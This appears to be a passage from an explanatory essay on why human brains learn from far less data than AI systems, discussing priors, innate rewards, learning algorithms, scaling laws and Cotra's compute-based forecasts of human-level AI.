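Good rules may be hard to find even if they are short. Cotra considered whether researchers could search for a compact, genome-like description of a learner instead of training every parameter of a brain-sized network. Her test case was a program that would learn new video games within minutes and have as many adjustable numbers as a mouse's genome has bytes. She calculated that finding one should have cost only about $2 million in 2020. Nobody had found one despite various attempts, which she took as substantial evidence that the search is harder than the genome's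 size suggests.

### What earlier experience can supply

Most comparisons of people with AI test people who have already learned a lot about the world. An adult playing a new video game expects to control the human-shaped figure, climb ladders and avoid spikes. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues redesigned a simple game to remove such clues, for example by replacing meaningful objects with plain blocks or hiding which surfaces would hold the player's weight. The time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20 when the main clues about objects were all hidden at once. Many players said they resorted to memorizing what worked.

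In a smaller related game, removing those clues hardly affected an AI program that learned by seeking out surprises, because it had never used them. The program did slow down when things that worked the same way no longer looked alike.

This is good evidence that people depend on what they already know when they learn a game. It can't show how much of that knowledge came from evolution and how much the players learned after birth. In a 2021 experiment, a program given a hand-written model of objects, physics, agents and goals learned simple games almost as quickly as people do. The program was not a deep neural network, so the result supports the claim about prior knowledge but doesn't show how a network could acquire it.

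Hinton gave more weight to priors in a panel discussion at CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT. He said people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that starts from nothing. The difference in efficiency is much smaller, he said, when the undergraduate is compared on a new task with a large language model, which can learn from a few examples in its context. He attributed human efficiency to "a very, very rich prior" and saw no reason why computers could not have one too. He also said artificial networks seem to store far more knowledge in each connection than brains do. This makes sense if brains have more connections than they have data to fill.

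Earlier learning explains why an adult picks up a new task quickly, but not how a child first acquires the prior. The explanation for that must be some combination of the senses, evolution, brain size and a better way of learning.

### Innate rewards

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has suggested that the genome's main contribution is a set of rewards. Hunger, pain, the reactions of other people and curiosity could direct a child's attention to the experiences they learn most from.

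The best evidence for this comes from programs designed to be curious. Many programs fail at the game *Montezuma's Revenge* because they almost never reach a reward by chance. Agent57, which gives itself a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score in that game and the 56 others in a well-known Atari collection. But it practised for far longer than any person would. Curiosity helped it find something to learn from, but learning quickly requires more than that.

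Simple rewards such as curiosity may be easy to rediscover. According to the essay, more specialized rewards, such as those for social behaviour, will probably require hand design or a search that uses a lot of compute, because evolution shaped them over hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes, who has written a great deal about rewards, doubts that they explain much of the gap.

### A different learning algorithm

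Byrnes thinks the brain uses a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet discovered. In a reply to the essay, he agreed that the size argument is consistent. If brains were like enormous language models, that would explain both their efficiency and why AI has not caught up. But he thinks the argument is wrong because brains differ from language models in too many other ways. They keep learning throughout life, they plan with a model of the world, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. He also says brains do not learn by direct imitation the way language models do in pretraining.

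Although these differences show that a brain is not just a scaled-up language model, they don't show that its algorithm needs less data. Hinton has also come to suspect that the brain does not use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each parameter. He now thinks backpropagation may be better than the brain's method. According to the essay, the known biologically realistic alternatives do no better than standard methods on current hardware, and often need extra computation.

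Byrnes also disagrees with the essay about how to count imagined experience. The essay treats world models such as EfficientZero V2's as a proven way to learn from less data. If AlphaZero had learned the rules of chess from 100 real games and then played its other 40 million "in its head", Byrnes would still count the 40 million. A person replaying a game in memory pays little attention to anything else, so for people imagination replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

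This objection depends on how fast the brain can imagine. Another reader asked whether most mental simulation might be unconscious and run many times faster than real life. If so, a person could fit in far more practice than their waking hours suggest. Byrnes does not find that plausible. The dispute matters little to a developer who is short of data, because training on imagined games reduces the number of real games needed, whether or not brains benefit in the same way.

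### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours, or 900 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 200 million miles, according to the essay, which is more than 200,000 times as many. Much of that total was ordinary service rather than necessary training, and a teenager who has just passed the test is not a very safe driver. Even so, nobody has trained a car to drive with only about 900 miles of experience.

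The essay's first explanation is that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Byrnes accepts this but says it isn't a full explanation. Developers could let a program explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read for the equivalent of 18 years, and then give it 30 hours of driving practice. He argues that no known general-purpose algorithm would drive well after that. If one did, someone would have used it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

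The essay's other explanation is size. The computer in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, which could hold at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. That is almost 5,000 times fewer than the brain's synapses, and a network too small for its task needs more data to compensate. According to the loss formula, a language model with 32 billion parameters trained on unlimited text would do no better than an infinitely large one trained on about 530 billion tokens. The constants for driving are unknown, but a small network may likewise need far more miles.

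A missing world model is a less likely explanation here, since both companies already train their systems inside learned simulations of traffic. The essay's author puts the chance at 60% that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. This larger model would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.

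The limited memory in a car doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because a company could train a much larger network in a data centre and test its driving in simulation after only a few hours of experience. Success would support the size argument even if the network were too big for any car. The 60% figure is a guess about such an experiment. Two years of driving would still be hundreds of times as much experience as a teenager gets.

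### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

Byrnes expects that, with the right algorithm, "one consumer gaming GPU" could train a human-level AI. He bases this mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and less on its sample efficiency. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that human-level AI is not close, because nobody knows how to make AI learn from as little data as the brain does. Both believe that current methods lack something fundamental, but they disagree about how soon someone will find it and how much would change afterwards.

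The essay rejects both forecasts. It predicts that larger networks, world models, replay and synthetic data will close most of the gap but require more compute. It estimates that training a human-level AI would take at least 1,000 times the compute that the best consumer chip can provide.

### Cotra's forecast and the cost of data

Cotra's 2020 report is the best-known attempt to turn the brain's size into a date. It asks when developers could afford to train AI powerful enough to raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. In her main method, such a model does ten times as much computation per second as a brain and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The training compute is then

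$$C = F \times H \times K N^{0.8}$$

F is the number of operations per second of the model's experience, and K × N^0.8 is the number of training examples. H, the horizon, is the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether the model did well on one example. This is about a second for predicting a word, but could be years for a long project. Her median estimates for training were 10^31 operations for horizons of around half a minute, 3 × 10^34 for around nine hours and 10^38 for around a year. Even the lowest is about 20,000 times the number of operations in the largest known training run.

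Cotra also considered basing her estimate on a person's lifetime. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs 10^24 in 32 years. She thought this was unlikely to be a good guide, because AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets and larger ones would need more still. The largest known training run has since used about 500 times as many operations as the brain would perform in those 32 years.

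The exponent of 0.8 came largely from the results of Kaplan and colleagues. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, acknowledged the later finding that data should grow in proportion to size. A participant in an online discussion of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time would therefore need ten times more compute than Cotra's method implied. Cotra's original estimate also used too little data per parameter. A reader of the update gave its original median as 22 trillion training examples. At 20 examples per parameter, the figure would be 6 × 10^15, about 270 times as many.

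This discovery made Cotra's forecast later, even though it showed developers how to reach any given performance with less compute. Her method uses the brain to fix the number of parameters in advance, so a need for more data can only raise the amount of compute required.

If the brain is oversized because animals lack data, that fixed number is probably too high. Another reader of the update argued that a network much smaller than a brain might reach human level, given enough data. Someone else replied that the larger network would still learn new things faster, which may be the ability that matters most. If so, a smaller network could do what people already know how to do but still learn more slowly than they do.

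Cotra's median date was in the 2050s, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges to be about twenty years too late. It mainly blames her estimate of how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for training. She assumed a gain of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figures show a threefold gain. Combined with growth in compute, the faster gain multiplied developers' effective compute by 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030.

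With growth of 3.6 times a year, needing 270 times as much data would delay the forecast date by more than four years. With growth of 10.7 times a year, the delay would be less than two and a half years. Errors about data therefore mattered less than errors about algorithms, but only if enough data exists, and the 6 × 10^15 examples would be 20 times the effective stock of text.

### How fast AI would improve under each view

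If the brain needs little data mainly because of its size, developers can reduce their need for data by buying more memory and compute, and progress should follow the growth of hardware. One reader of the essay expects the largest models to grow from about ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion, and expects suitable hardware in three to five years. That reader thinks such models could reach a limited kind of human-level AI but would still learn deep skills slowly, so they would not quickly lead to superintelligence. However, the loss formula implies that making a model a hundred times larger would reduce the data it needs by well under a factor of ten.

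If the brain needs little data because of priors learned from experience, models would probably also improve steadily, since each generation can start new tasks with more knowledge than the last. Progress is harder to forecast if the explanation is evolved priors and rewards. A few good handwritten rules might be enough, or researchers might have to repeat part of evolution's search. Cotra estimated that the whole search took 10^41 operations.

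A better algorithm could bring the most sudden change. Nobody knows when researchers will find one, but existing data centres could run it immediately, and limits on large training runs would do less to slow it. Forethought expects automated researchers to overcome the data bottleneck, which depends on such an algorithm being possible. The brain is stronger evidence that one is possible if neither its size nor its prior explains most of its data efficiency.

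Even without a breakthrough, AI's slow learning may not protect many jobs. The essay points out that a company pays to train a model once and can then run copies wherever they cost less than a person's wages. If AI still needed 100 times as much data as people, people would keep their advantage mainly in work that changes faster than a company can collect data to retrain its models.
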